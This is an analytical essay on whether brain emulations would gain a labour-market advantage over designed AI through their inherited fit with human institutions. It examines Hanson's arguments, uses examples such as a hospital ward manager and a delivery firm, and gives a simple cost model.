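# Whether an economy built around human minds favours brain emulations over newly designed AI

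## Emulations, designed AI and the claim about fit

A brain emulation, or em, is a computer model of a particular scanned brain, accurate enough to behave as that person would. Nobody has yet made one of a human brain. The economist Robin Hanson argues that if people ever do, emulations would have an advantage over other artificial intelligence (AI) in the labour market, because languages, firms, laws, tools and jobs have developed around the details of human minds, which emulations would share. Critics reply that other AI can acquire the same fit cheaply, that emulations would cost far more to run, and that the economy will re-adapt to whichever minds arrive first. The underlying dispute is over how much a newcomer gains from being compatible with what is already in place.

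### The human assumptions in one job

NHS Jobs' *Ward Manager* (2026) advertises a post at The Christie, a cancer hospital in Manchester. Part of the work is reading, writing and talking. The manager keeps patient records, reports accidents, orders stock, gathers information for the daily staffing and bed meetings, and passes news between families and the clinical team. The manager does all this through conversations with people, and through forms and screens made for people. *Interface fit* is the ability to use these.

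The advertisement also describes the kind of person required, someone who handles confidential matters "requiring empathy, persuasion and reassurance", supports staff who have to give unwelcome news, knows their own limitations, and sets an example to juniors. Colleagues rely on these traits in ways they would struggle to list. For example, they can guess how the manager will take a complaint and roughly what a tired manager will forget. *Behavioural fit* means having the motives, habits, norms and typical errors that colleagues and customers expect.

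*Institutional fit* means matching the job roles, chains of command, contracts and laws that assume human workers. The manager's post, for example, comes with a delegated budget and a part in disciplinary and sickness procedures. The manager appraises other staff and, in their own appraisal, names their learning goals and support needs. They must also keep up their professional registration as a nurse.

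The law on dangerous medicines shows how specific these assumptions can get. Under University Hospitals Birmingham's *CD procedure*, the registered nurse or operating department practitioner in charge of a ward is responsible for its controlled drugs, and national regulations define the classes of people who may possess and supply such drugs in their professional work. A machine belongs to none of those classes, however capable it is. *The Misuse of Drugs Regulations 2001*, a critique named after the regulations it discusses, points out that the law has to change as more health professions take on extended roles. Nurses and pharmacists who prescribe independently could not prescribe most of these drugs until the regulations were amended. Changing a regulation to admit a new kind of worker is an example of a *fitting cost*, the one-off cost of making a kind of mind work within existing arrangements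 or of changing them to suit it.

This three-way sorting is new here. Hanson treats fit as a single thing, but the three kinds may well have different prices, and a system can have one without the others. (The ward manager also takes blood and inserts cannulas. Any software would need a robot body for that, whatever its origin, so the argument about fit concerns the rest of the job.)

### What an emulation is

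The standard account of brain emulation is Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a technical roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The basic idea is to scan a particular brain in detail and build a software model so faithful that, on suitable hardware, it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. In their terms, a simulation reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation does so through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail.

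Sandberg and Bostrom also define simulation and emulation formally. Let a system have a state x(t) that changes with its inputs I by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and let it produce outputs O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with rules F and G, simulates the first if the same inputs and nearly the same starting state lead to the same outputs, within a tolerance. It emulates the first if F is also the same rule as f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Probably no model of a brain could meet this definition exactly, since brains are plausibly chaotic and tiny initial differences would grow until the model and the original diverged. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore accept a weaker standard, on which the emulation's behaviour stays within the range expected of the original under the same noise. That is enough for employment, since a ward manager remains the same person despite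 ordinary variation in behaviour, such as after a bad night's sleep.

Hanson (2016), in *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*, lists three technologies needed to make an emulation: scanning, cell modelling and computing. Scanning has to record the brain's cells and their connections. In current practice, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), researchers chemically fix a dead brain, cut it into slices often only tens of nanometres thick, image the slices, and use software to trace each cell from one slice to the next. This process destroys the original brain. Cell models have to supply the rule by which each type of cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. Computers have to run all the modelled cells together, fast and cheaply enough to be useful. Zanichelli and colleagues add recordings of living brains at work to these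 requirements, because a wiring diagram alone does not show how the connected cells behave.

Emulating a brain does not require understanding how the brain as a whole produces thought. Sandberg and Bostrom say it requires some functional knowledge, if only to tell which data matter, but far less than a full theory of the mind. Speaking to the science journalist John Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson compared the choice to getting an old program to run on a new computer. One way is to watch the program, guess how it works and write a new one that imitates it. The other is to write an emulator, which makes the new computer behave like the old one, so that the old program runs unchanged even if nobody knows how it works.

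The case for inherited fit depends on that second route. A ward manager has a sense of when to press a grieving family for a decision and when to wait, but hardly any of it is written down. Engineers who emulated the manager would not have to write it down, because they would copy it along with the rest of the manager's mind.

It is less certain than the analogy suggests that an emulation would keep a human mind's fit with the economy. Sandberg and Bostrom rank success in levels, from a parts list up to an emulation that keeps most of one individual's memories and skills. They place "social role-fit emulation" beyond these levels, meaning an emulation that can fill and be accepted in some social role, such as a normally human job. In the limiting case, people who knew the original could not tell whether a reply came from the person or the copy. The economic argument needs social role-fit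 emulation, but the roadmap sets it aside as poorly understood and hard to measure. Sandberg and Bostrom say it is not obvious how far success at the lower levels would bring it about.

### Designed AI and the awkward case of language models

Designed AI means any AI that is not copied from a particular brain. In 2016 Hanson mostly had conventional software in mind. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), an interview for a digital-economy centre at MIT, he said that traditional machines and software are very different from humans, whereas brain emulations (ems) are similar enough to be very close substitutes. He argued that when two kinds of worker are very different, each can be better at many tasks, so both keep plenty of work. Close substitutes cannot divide the work as easily, and if ems are much better than people at any jobs, they are probably better at nearly all of them.

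Language models blur this contrast. A language model is a neural network that engineers train to predict text, most of which people wrote. No one scans a brain to make it, so it counts as designed AI. But training on this text gives it a good deal of interface fit from the start, so it can read the ward's policies and draft the manager's emails. It also gains some behavioural fit, because the text contains many examples of people being tactful, evasive or encouraging.

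Zanichelli and colleagues use the example of a language model to distinguish emulation from imitation. A model trained on somebody's diary, they suggest, will convincingly reproduce the diarist's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it will most likely make something up, whereas a true emulation would recall the memory or report that it had none. The diary contains far too little information to determine the structure of the diarist's brain.

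That argument is persuasive about copying one person, but an employer does not usually need a particular person. The Christie needs someone who behaves as a competent ward manager would, and the writings of millions of people are a much better guide to that than one diary is to its writer's childhood. The harder issue is that much of what good managers do is never written down, so a model trained on the writings may go wrong in the situations nobody described. Much of the dispute depends on how large that gap is and how much it costs to close, which are empirical questions.

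*Brain-derived AI*, another in-between category, would borrow or alter parts of the brain's design without copying a whole person. Hanson expects emulation to encourage it, because once engineers can usefully separate parts of an em's brain, developers of other robots could build those parts into their own systems.

### The claim

Hanson is an associate professor of economics at George Mason University. His page, *Robin D. Hanson*, lists master's degrees in physics and philosophy and nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA. He was also a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute until it closed in 2024. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) described in detail what an economy run by emulations might look like, from wages to the cooling of cities. Emulations face little competition from designed AI in that scenario, because he assumed that other AI would be less than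 halfway to human-level abilities when emulations arrived.

Hanson's claim about fit is easier to see in his shorter pieces. In *Human Legacies*, published later in 2016, he wrote that ems could "fit much more directly and easily into the various social slots" of human society, so that firms, professions and cities need not change much at first. The plainest statement is in *Can Human-Like Software Win?*, an August 2017 blog post with reader polls. There he imagined human minds and other software on the same sort of hardware, and credited human software with being "well matched to complex existing social systems, such as language, firms, law, and government". His post *How Does Brain Code Differ?* takes the comparison further using *brain code*, his term for the structures in a human brain seen as software that could run on other hardware. He still held the view in 2023, when he wrote in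 *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, a Quillette essay against a pause in AI research, that ems may long remain more cost-effective than other AI on many important tasks.

Put as an argument, the claim has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People have adapted the economy, in detail, to human minds.
2. Emulations inherit that adaptation.
3. Other kinds of mind must pay to acquire it.
4. So emulations have an advantage over other kinds of mind, other things being equal.

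Few people would deny that the economy suits human minds, but they might disagree about whether it does so "in detail". If only a few broad features of human minds matter to employers, such as the ability to read and hold a conversation, then a designed system can match them. If thousands of small features matter, many of which nobody has ever listed, matching them would take much more work.

Emulations seem most likely to inherit interface and behavioural fit from humans, and less likely to inherit institutional fit. An emulation of a registered nurse would have the nurse's training and habits, but the rules on registration and controlled drugs apply to persons, and a legislature or court would have to decide whether the copy counted as one. Like designed AI, emulations would take some work to fit into the economy.

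Hanson thinks competition and deliberate design would shape AIs to think and act roughly like humans, so that they fit smoothly into roughly human-shaped roles. He therefore does not claim that designed AI is shut out of such roles, only that emulations have a cost advantage, which other costs could outweigh. He also grants that ordinary software has an inherited advantage of its own, because programmers have spent longer matching it to artificial hardware.

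### Three separate questions

People who argue about emulations often conflate three questions that need different evidence: which kind of mind arrives first, which is cheaper per hour of work, and which wins once both run on the same hardware.

Which technology arrives first depends on the pace of research. In 2016 Hanson guessed that emulations would come first, within roughly a century. He had informally asked experienced AI researchers how far their own subfields had come in the past twenty years, and they typically said 5 to 10 per cent of the way to human-level ability. Dividing twenty years by those fractions gave him an estimate of two to four centuries for ordinary AI. That estimate now looks much too long. By 2023 Hanson himself wrote that the best AIs seemed to pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. Many offices now use designed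 AI, while the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts the emulation of a human brain a few decades off. Designed AI therefore looks likely to come first, the reverse of what *The Age of Em* assumed. Arriving first would not guarantee a lasting advantage, however. Hanson thought traditional robots might eventually outdo emulations at nearly every job and so end the era he had predicted for them.

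An emulation that fits a job well may still be too expensive to use because of its *running cost*, the cost of one hour's worth of work once the system exists. An emulated ward manager might need no training and still lose the post if running a whole brain cost more per hour than a human manager's salary, or more than a designed system plus a human to cover its gaps. Hanson accepts that brain code uses an entire brain even to carry out a simple sequence of steps, which is a disadvantage wherever a short program would do.

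Hanson has tried hardest to analyse competition between emulations and designed AI on shared hardware. In this scenario, both already exist and have access to the same cheap computers. Designers choose whichever is more cost-effective for each application, so the two may well divide the work with no overall winner. Running costs still matter, because one may need more hardware than the other. But ordinary software loses the advantage it now has from running on machines that improve far faster than brains do.

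Which kind of mind arrives first could still affect that contest. Discussing how anyone can influence the distant future, Hanson suggests that the more you fill the world with things like you, the more the world will adjust to match them. He was writing about people and their descendants, but the point also applies to machines, and it works against emulations if designed AI comes first. Hospitals might have spent decades rebuilding their records, job roles and drug rules around designed AI before an emulated ward manager applied for a job.

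## The argument that inherited fit gives emulations an advantage

Hanson built his case for inherited fit in three short texts with different purposes. *Human Legacies*, from December 2016, is mainly about how people today can influence the distant future. *Can Human-Like Software Win?* followed in August 2017. *How Does Brain Code Differ?* is harder to date. In it Hanson calls *The Age of Em* his first book, which suggests that his second, dated January 2018 on his web page, was out or on its way. Another post on his blog Overcoming Bias, *A Tangled Task Future*, connects several of their ideas.

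Hanson had conventional software in mind and gave only one sentence to code derived from statistical analysis of large datasets. Engineers now make the most capable AI systems by training them on such datasets, so some of his contrasts between brains and software describe an older kind of software.

### Old jobs and gradual change

In *Human Legacies*, Hanson compares two possible futures. In the first, designed robots replace human workers directly. In the second, brain emulations replace human workers, and designed robots may later replace the emulations. He expects the second to preserve more of today's institutions.

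On his account, ems first take over existing jobs much as they are. Engineers then alter em brains, but an alteration is worthwhile only if it makes the em more productive in the jobs and working relationships of the time. Most useful alterations would also be small, so minds and jobs would change together gradually. When designed robots become good enough to compete, the economy is still organised in a recognisably human way. This gives robot developers a further reason to make brain-derived AI, since em-like parts suit such an economy.

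In the essay, Hanson concedes that ordinary robots could also take the places of humans while leaving industries and firms much as they were. Larger changes become likely if machines differ so much from people in cost or productivity that other arrangements work better. If robots can fit in even better by borrowing pieces of em brains, employers could get that benefit without running a whole emulation.

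Hanson's own picture of an em economy is also hard to reconcile with gradual change. Most ems would be copies of fewer than a thousand people, and a typical one would run about a thousand times as fast as a human. Employers would train one em and then copy it, and many copies would end after a single short task. Clans of copies would negotiate their own legal rules, and em democracies would probably weight votes by speed. Existing workplace rules would fit copied workers poorly, because employment contracts are written for someone who can be in only one place and disciplinary hearings rely on the person who turns up being the one who broke the rule.

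An em could still read the forms and understand its colleagues, so it would keep its interface and behavioural fit. It would keep its institutional fit mainly if it ran as a single copy at roughly human speed. But employers would want ems in large part because they could be copied cheaply and run at high speed.

### Fit as past investment

In *Can Human-Like Software Win?*, Hanson considers a contest between human-like and other software running on the same hardware. He attributes each side's advantages to past investment, both in improving that kind of software and in making other systems fit it.

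Ems could use English grammar and contract law without redeveloping them, even though neither was developed for ems. Nothing would already be adapted to a wholly new kind of software. Hanson uses that point against people who expect unfamiliar kinds of software to beat both brains and present-day programs because they would be free of human biases, have more reliable memory and modify themselves more easily. He replies that familiar software can have the same advantages, so they are no reason to expect a new kind to win.

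Language models weaken the reply. In 2017 a general-purpose model trained on text was close to being one of those new kinds of software, but some existing capital was already suited to it. Its training text let it draw on part of the investment in language that ems would inherit. Any system that can use this capital benefits from it, whether or not the system descends from a brain.

### How scarcity may have shaped brain code

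*How Does Brain Code Differ?* gives a reason to think that brains are good as well as familiar. Its argument relies on three ideas from software engineering, which a payroll program can illustrate.

*Modularity* means dividing a system into parts so that changing one forces few changes in the others. If a payroll program keeps its tax rates in a separate file, a programmer can update them without changing anything else. *Abstraction* means replacing many similar parts with fewer, more general ones. For instance, one routine that takes a pay scale as input could replace separate routines for drivers, cleaners and managers. *Code rot* is the growing difficulty of changing software usefully as people repeatedly adapt it. After years of special cases for bonuses, mergers and new laws, edits keep breaking other parts of the program, and eventually rewriting it takes less work than continuing to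 adapt it.

Hanson says that programmers, who have memory to spare, start a new task by looking for existing code that needs only light editing. If they find none, they write new code from scratch and limit its links to older code. They put only limited effort into finding the best organisation, because the program will rot and need replacing anyway. The resulting software is modular but not very well organised.

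Evolution could not start from scratch each time it added an ability. Brain tissue takes up volume and burns energy, and because brains do not separate software from hardware, each new ability needed physical room. That room could come from a bigger brain, the loss of an old ability, or a more economical way of representing what was already there. Hanson argues that over a very long time this pressure produced code that is "better integrated and abstracted, but less modular" than the code people write.

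He uses the account to explain why brains tolerate local damage, and why nobody can usefully detach a small piece of one to do a small task. It would also explain why the inherited systems that people learn with show little sign of rot, even though individual minds stiffen with age. (Ems would stiffen too. *Human Legacies* has them retiring after a subjective career of perhaps a century or two.)

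There is decent evidence that brains spread work across many regions. Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues (2025), in *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, recorded more than 600,000 neurons across 279 brain areas in mice that turned a wheel to move an image on a screen. Activity related to the coming movement and responses to reward appeared almost everywhere in the brain, while signals about the image came from a narrower range of regions. Activity in a region does not prove that the task needs that region. Other experimenters have silenced regions that seemed central to a decision and found little change in behaviour, which is consistent with Hanson's point about redundancy.

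The *Brain Inspired* podcast episode *BI 152 Michael L. Anderson* describes a related idea, neural reuse. Anderson holds that each brain area takes part in several mental functions, working with different areas for each. For example, an area might help with attention alongside some areas and with working memory alongside others. He regards this as strong evidence against a modular view of the brain.

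Hanson says in *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson* (2016), notes published by Open Philanthropy, that the brain appears to consist of many modules with different structures. This description is compatible with the later one if "module" here means a distinct part and "modular" there means having parts that depend little on one another. A brain can have many specialised parts with dense connections between them.

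It is less clear that scarcity would make a brain less modular. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) simulated the evolution of small neural networks that had to recognise patterns on an eight-pixel "retina". Selection favoured only performance in some runs, while in others it also favoured lower connection costs, measured mainly by the length of the connections.

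After 25,000 generations, the networks with a connection cost were much more modular. They scored 0.42 on a standard measure of how far connections stay within clusters, compared with 0.18 for the others. They also performed slightly better and adapted far faster to a new task that combined the same subproblems differently, typically mastering it in 3 generations, compared with 65 for the others. When the order of the two tasks was reversed, the figures were 12 and 222.5 generations.

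This is a problem for Hanson's argument, because wiring is a large part of what makes brain hardware scarce. Clune and colleagues cite several studies suggesting that evolution has minimised the total length of the brain's wiring. Their main task split into a left half and a right half that had little to share, so a shortage of space might favour common parts where subproblems overlap more. But connection costs also raised modularity, though less, on a task that did not split at all.

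A 2015 follow-up, *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, found that connection costs also produced hierarchy, meaning modules made of smaller modules. Hierarchy improved adaptability even after the researchers controlled for modularity. In *Evolutionary Optimization Reveals Structural Constraints on Reservoir Architecture for Spatiotemporal Chaos* (2026), simulated evolution produced networks with parts separate enough to have distinct roles but not so separate that the network fragmented.

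These are small simulated networks, and real brains faced many other pressures. Still, scarcity does seem to produce better-organised and more adaptable systems, as Hanson argued. But it seems to do so by making them more modular, which counts against his expectation that good organisation would come at the expense of modularity.

### Whether artificial code rots faster

The computer scientist Daniel Lemire had already disputed Hanson's claim about software rot in 2015. He argued that heavy patching over many years had made software such as the Apache web server and the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, more flexible.

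Hanson replies in *Why Does Software Rot?*, also on Overcoming Bias, by distinguishing a system's architecture from its content. Content is whatever people can easily add or change without changing the rest, and architecture is everything else. On this account, Linux has lasted because its architecture suits a stable problem, so programmers can keep adding content. When a new problem needs a different architecture, they mostly have to start again.

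The distinction is sensible, but it changes the comparison between brains and programs. If systems last because their architecture matches the problem well, well-designed software can last too, and an old brain may be durable because the problems it handles are old. Hanson also lists species among the things that become fragile as they adapt, which makes it harder to argue that evolution found a general way to avoid rot.

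### Why each kind of code keeps its tasks

Besides the quality of brain code, its fit matters because tasks are connected. Hanson observes that recent investment in using one kind of code for a task makes it cheaper to keep using that kind. Each kind also coordinates more easily with code of the same kind, so it has an advantage where it already does the neighbouring tasks. Brain code and artificial code therefore tend to form clusters.

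The effect should be strongest for *tangled tasks*, which workers must coordinate with many other tasks. Firms already group these into jobs, and jobs into teams, because coordination is easier inside one head than between people. Moving one tangled task to a different kind of worker can force changes in all the tasks connected to it, so the fitting cost is high. Hanson compares automation to untangling a heap of cables, where it makes sense to start with the loosest one.

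*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) derives a similar clustering effect mathematically, for AI working alongside people. In its model a job is a sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, or AI can do it with a person's help. AI can also do several adjacent steps in a row, with a person helping only at the last. Such a chain costs

t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ),

where t is the cost of the assisted attempt at the last step and each q is the probability that the AI gets one step right.

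Suppose a payroll clerk can query an odd timesheet in 4 minutes. AI with help also takes 4 minutes per attempt but succeeds only 80 per cent of the time, so it needs 4 / 0.8 = 5 minutes on average, and the clerk should do this step if it is considered alone. The next step, correcting the pay record, takes the clerk 10 minutes and the AI 5, on the same assumptions. Splitting the steps therefore takes 4 + 5 = 9 minutes. If the AI instead does both in a single 4-minute attempt, and both must succeed, the average is 4 / (0.8 × 0.8) = 6.25 minutes. Giving the AI both steps is therefore faster, even though the clerk is faster at the query alone. If the AI's success rate on the query fell to 50 per cent, doing both steps would take it 10 minutes, and the clerk would keep the query.

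The saving in this model comes from handing work over to a person less often, and it does not depend on whether neighbouring workers have similar minds. Clustering therefore protects brain code while people do most of the connected work, but it would protect designed AI just as well in a firm where AI had already taken over that work.

### A delivery firm as an example

Hanson sorts tasks rather than whole jobs. At a small delivery firm, for example, he would split the jobs of the manager, the payroll clerk and the dispatcher into their separate tasks.

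| Task | Present worker | What it must fit with | Code the theory favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing which contracts to accept | Manager | Customers, rosters, routes, wages, law | Brain code |
| Settling a quarrel over shifts | Manager | Drivers, rosters, employment rules | Brain code |
| Calculating pay from approved hours | Payroll clerk | Timesheets, tax tables | Artificial code |
| Ruling on disputed overtime | Payroll clerk | Contracts, law, drivers, manager | Brain code |
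| Finding the shortest route | Dispatcher | Addresses, traffic data | Artificial code |
| Watching the vans' positions | Dispatcher | Location signals, routes | Artificial code |
| Reassigning deliveries after a breakdown | Dispatcher | Drivers, customers, routes, rosters, wages | Unclear |

The manager's tasks are broad, and the considerations behind them change slowly. Hanson counts making decisions, resolving conflicts and determining compliance as more tangled kinds of work, and monitoring as less tangled. The clerk's overtime rulings are a case of determining compliance. Hanson also counts planning as more tangled, but finding the shortest route between fixed addresses depends on very little else in the firm. Using a whole brain to calculate pay would be wasteful because the calculation is a short sequence of steps.

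Reassigning deliveries after a breakdown is hard to classify. The work changes by the minute, which favours artificial code, but the dispatcher also has to know which driver will agree to an extra run and which customer will tolerate a late parcel, and that favours brain code. Hanson says that some low-level tasks are highly tangled and that brains have the advantage in those. He does not say how much tangling it takes to outweigh rapid change, so his theory does not settle which kind of code would do this job better.

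The advantage of being human-like also depends on how much other work has been automated first. Initially, the dispatcher coordinates mostly with people. Once software finds the routes, tracks the vans and calculates the wages, much of the coordination for a reassignment is with software, and part of the advantage is gone. But the drivers and customers are still people. An em dispatcher would inherit the skill of talking to them, while a designed system would have to learn it from records, from training text or on the job.

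### What the theory predicts

Hanson expects brains to manage the big picture and artificial code to manage the details. In a hierarchy, brain code should stay common near the top, where decisions are slower and draw on more of the organisation. Artificial code should take over narrow tasks near the bottom, especially those that change quickly. If automation proceeds as he describes, it should first reach the tasks least connected to others, and the hardest to automate should be those that brains do together with many connected tasks.

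Hanson notes that people who do tangled tasks tend to earn more, particularly in large organisations. Employers would therefore often save the most by automating the tasks that are hardest to automate, which gives them a commercial reason to try.

Hanson's most distinctive prediction is that code written by artificial code, which he calls code-cubed, should be more modular than code written by people, worse organised, and quicker to rot. He reasons that a well-integrated brain passes some of its coherence on to the programs it writes, while a less integrated program has less to pass on. Artificial code also writes fast and has plenty of empty memory, so there is little reason to economise. His example is a compiler, which translates a programmer's source code into instructions for a machine. When the source changes, programmers run the compiler again and discard the old output, because editing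 it would be harder. He would choose human authors for software that has to stay adaptable.

Language models do not fit neatly into this scheme. People write the training program, which sets the model's internal connection strengths, so by Hanson's definition the model is itself code-cubed. Any program the model writes is a further step away from a brain and should rot even faster if quality falls at each step. AI-written software is therefore a severe test of his account of brain quality, though it provides little evidence about fit.

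### Fit and brain quality are different advantages

*A Tangled Task Future* credits human brain software with two "huge advantages": other systems have long been adapting to human brains, and brains contain a wide set of mental tools that work together very well. Hanson often argues for both at once, but either could be true without the other.

If a brain emulation worked in an economy that another species had built, with no human languages, firms or laws, it would lose nearly all its fit, even though its mental tools would be as well integrated as ever. A mediocre program that had learned office etiquette from millions of emails would fit a human economy despite its limited quality.

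Both advantages favour brains in tangled human work, so the survival of human managers would be evidence for either. Other tasks would separate them better. Coordinating hundreds of interacting programs in a data centre is tangled but involves few human customs, so a brain should do well there only if the claim about quality is right. Writing a letter of condolence to a customer's widow needs little coordination with other work but depends heavily on shared human feeling and convention, so any advantage brains have there would come mostly from fit.

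An advantage from fit would fade as tools, jobs and laws adapted to other minds, while an advantage from quality would last until somebody built something as good. For tasks that brains have done recently, alongside many other tasks that brains do, Hanson claims only "at least a small temporary advantage" for brain code, which is much weaker than "huge". The two phrases describe somewhat different things, since the small advantage comes from recent use and the huge one from tools and standards that have built up around brains over a much longer time. But he gives no size for either, and the case for ems depends heavily on which description is more accurate.

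He argues for a longer-lasting advantage by comparing human minds to legacy systems, old systems that stay in use because so much else depends on them. Often nobody has enough incentive to redesign such a system from scratch, so people keep adapting it, and he asks why human minds could not last in the same way. He suggests that distant descendants of brain software might still use a descendant of natural language and make agreements under a descendant of contract law. The language and the law could plausibly last that way, but it is less certain that their users would have to descend from brains, since a designed system that can read a contract also has a use for contract law.

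### Whether an integrated brain is hard to match

Evidence that brains are integrated does not by itself show that other systems will struggle to match them. Hanson expects a struggle partly because he thinks the key to intelligence is having many mental tools, none of them fully general, as he said in AI Impacts' 2019 interview *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. If he is right, no single discovery would be enough to match a brain, because improving one tool would leave the others unchanged. He added that examples of big single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance could change his mind.

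In 2016, staff at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, suggested to Hanson that an eventual AI might be very complicated, but that a small number of learning methods could produce that complexity. Language models have developed much more in that way. Engineers trained a single network that acquired translation, arithmetic and tact together, rather than writing a separate tool for each and then struggling to connect them. So the brain may well contain a great many tools, as Hanson says, without that being much of an obstacle to newly designed AI.

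Trained networks also differ from handwritten programs in that they have a fixed number of connections during training, so new abilities have to share space with old ones, much as Hanson says they did in the brain. His contrast between brains with limited space and programmers with unlimited room for new code therefore does not apply to trained networks.

But sharing space does not guarantee good organisation. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared small networks that each draw one picture. Some came from Picbreeder, an open-ended evolutionary experiment, and others from standard training, which repeatedly adjusts a network's connections to bring its output closer to a target. A network of each kind could draw the same skull, but the trained one had split single concepts into disconnected pieces and mixed unrelated ones together.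 The evolved network kept each concept whole and largely separate from the others, and adjusting its connections varied the picture in far more meaningful ways.

This partly supports Hanson, since an evolutionary search produced better organisation than ordinary engineering did. But he predicted that code-cubed would be highly modular, and the trained network, which is code-cubed by his definition, was badly organised and badly separated. Evolution itself may not explain the better organisation, since Kumar and colleagues expect similar disorder from evolutionary methods with a single fixed goal. They also describe their setting as a toy domain, far from a working language model.

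Both networks drew the same skull, so a competitor can match a system's output without matching its internal order. Poor organisation may show up later, when the system has to learn something new or handle a situation its training hardly covered. An employer would notice this if the job kept changing, but might never notice it otherwise.

Integration also creates a difficulty within Hanson's argument. *How Does Brain Code Differ?* describes the brain as a tangled package that is hard to break into useful parts, so rivals would struggle to copy it piecemeal. In *Human Legacies*, engineers learn to separate parts of em brains, which lets them improve ems but also lets designed robots come to share ems' fit. The easier the parts are to separate, the sooner designed AI can use what makes brains valuable. If they stay hard to separate, ems will keep their advantage for longer but will be hard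 to improve.

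## Objections and a model of when fit outweighs cost

Hanson doesn't estimate the size of the advantage from fit, so it is unclear how much extra running cost it could outweigh. A simple model, devised for this report, illustrates the trade-off. It is not part of Hanson's case, and most of its inputs are round numbers chosen for easy arithmetic.

Suppose that emulations and designed AI could do a certain class of work equally well. Designed AI is the cheaper choice when

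c_D + F/Q < c_E.

Here c_D and c_E are the running costs of designed AI and of emulations, in dollars an hour. F is how much more it costs to fit designed AI than to fit an emulation. Q is the number of hours the system works before it needs fitting again.

Let F be $10 billion, c_D be $1 and Q be 1 billion hours, which is about what 500,000 full-time workers do in a year. Fitting then adds $10 to each hour, so designed AI costs $11 an hour in total.

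| Running cost of an emulation | Hours before refitting (Q) | Full cost of designed AI | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8,000 | 1 billion | $11.00 | Designed AI |
| $2 | 1 billion | $11.00 | Emulation |
| $2 | 10 billion | $2.00 | Neither |
| $2 | 20 billion | $1.50 | Designed AI |

The $8,000 figure is near the low end of one estimate for running an emulation on present-day chips. At that price designed AI is far cheaper overall, and its extra fitting cost would have to reach almost $8 trillion for emulations to match it. If cheaper computing cut the cost of an emulation to $2 an hour, the emulation would be cheaper overall despite costing twice as much to run. Designed AI would then match it only if one round of fitting served 10 billion hours of work.

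Fit therefore matters most when the difference in running cost is small in dollars, even if it is large as a ratio. Suppose an emulation always needs 8,000 times as much computing as designed AI. When computing is cheap enough for the emulation to cost $2 an hour, designed AI costs a small fraction of a cent to run, but the $10 for fitting remains. Hanson's argument thus depends heavily on his assumption of cheap, shared hardware. However, fitting is largely skilled mental labour, so cheap artificial minds would probably lower its price too.

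In *Software Rot & the Economics of Code*, a 2025 podcast interview, Hanson still regarded code rot as inevitable in large codebases. In the model, rot lowers Q, the hours of work a designed system does before it must be rewritten and F paid again. If the system does 500 million hours of work a year and lasts two years, Q is 1 billion. If rot halves its life, its full cost rises from $11 to $21 an hour, and an emulation costing $15 an hour becomes the cheaper option. Against an emulation costing $8,000 an hour, rot would hardly matter, because the designed system would still be cheaper even if its owners spent the $10 billion again every day.

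F includes only the refitting that emulations would avoid. An emulated ward manager would also have to relearn part of the job after a change in drug law or a new records system, so that relearning doesn't count.

### Matching behaviour without copying a brain

A ward manager's colleagues see only what the manager says and does, so a system with a quite different internal design could suit them equally well if it behaved in the same way. Belkin makes this point in *Lena, or the road not taken* (2026), about a short story in which people put millions of copies of one scanned man to work. Belkin argues that nobody needs to simulate a human to distil what humans do.

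But the behaviour that matters includes responses to new situations, and an employer can test only a few of these in advance. An emulation would come with the untested responses as well as the tested ones. In an argument about safety, Eth (2017) adds in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* that brains tolerate small errors, so a slightly faulty emulation might still behave sensibly, and that psychology and psychiatry already offer ways to look for antisocial tendencies in human minds. Employers would at least know roughly which failings to check for.

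An AI may also need to do more than match the visible result of one task. In a conversation with the research organisation Epoch AI, the economist Phil Trammell passed on an example from Pamela Mishkin of OpenAI. Mishkin had to email Trammell about an argument and then discuss it with him on a video call. A language model might have written the email faster and better, but Mishkin would have had to learn the model's terms before the call. It was quicker to write the email herself, because part of the value of writing it was what she remembered afterwards.

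The difficulty in this example arises for a system that can do only the email. A system that could do both tasks would avoid it, because it would carry its memory from one to the other. Trammell expects the economic effects of automation to arrive later, and then more suddenly, than a count of automatable tasks suggests. If so, emulations' advantage in work whose tasks are hard to separate would seem secure for years and then disappear quickly.

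Training on human records reduces F further, because developers get much of the fit along with the system's general abilities. Belkin notes that AI is already taking over report writing, translation and software development, which writers of stories about uploaded brains had imagined uploads doing. The rest of F is the cost of supplying what the records leave out. Hospital files, for example, contain the email a manager sent to a grieving family, but not the three the manager decided against sending. Experiments on how closely language models resemble people give some idea of how large this gap is. It should also shrink with use, since a system working on a ward can record situations that nobody used to write down.

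### Sharing the cost of fitting

A developer who fits one designed system to a job can copy it to every employer with the same job. If the fitting cost $10 billion and the copies did 100 billion hours of work, it would add only 10 cents to the cost of each hour.

Emulations can also spread costs over many copies, as Hanson assumes in his scenario of training one emulation and copying it. Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* lists copyability and skill transfer among the advantages that digital minds of either kind could have over people. Copying is therefore a strong reason to expect both kinds to undercut human workers, but it favours designed AI over emulations only by spreading any extra fitting cost over more hours of work.

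Some fitting is also too local to share widely. A reader commenting on the economist Bryan Caplan's critical review of *The Age of Em* (Econlib, 2016) suggested that an employer could switch an em off after each task. Hanson replied that workers in many jobs learn useful things over time about their customers, tools and suppliers.

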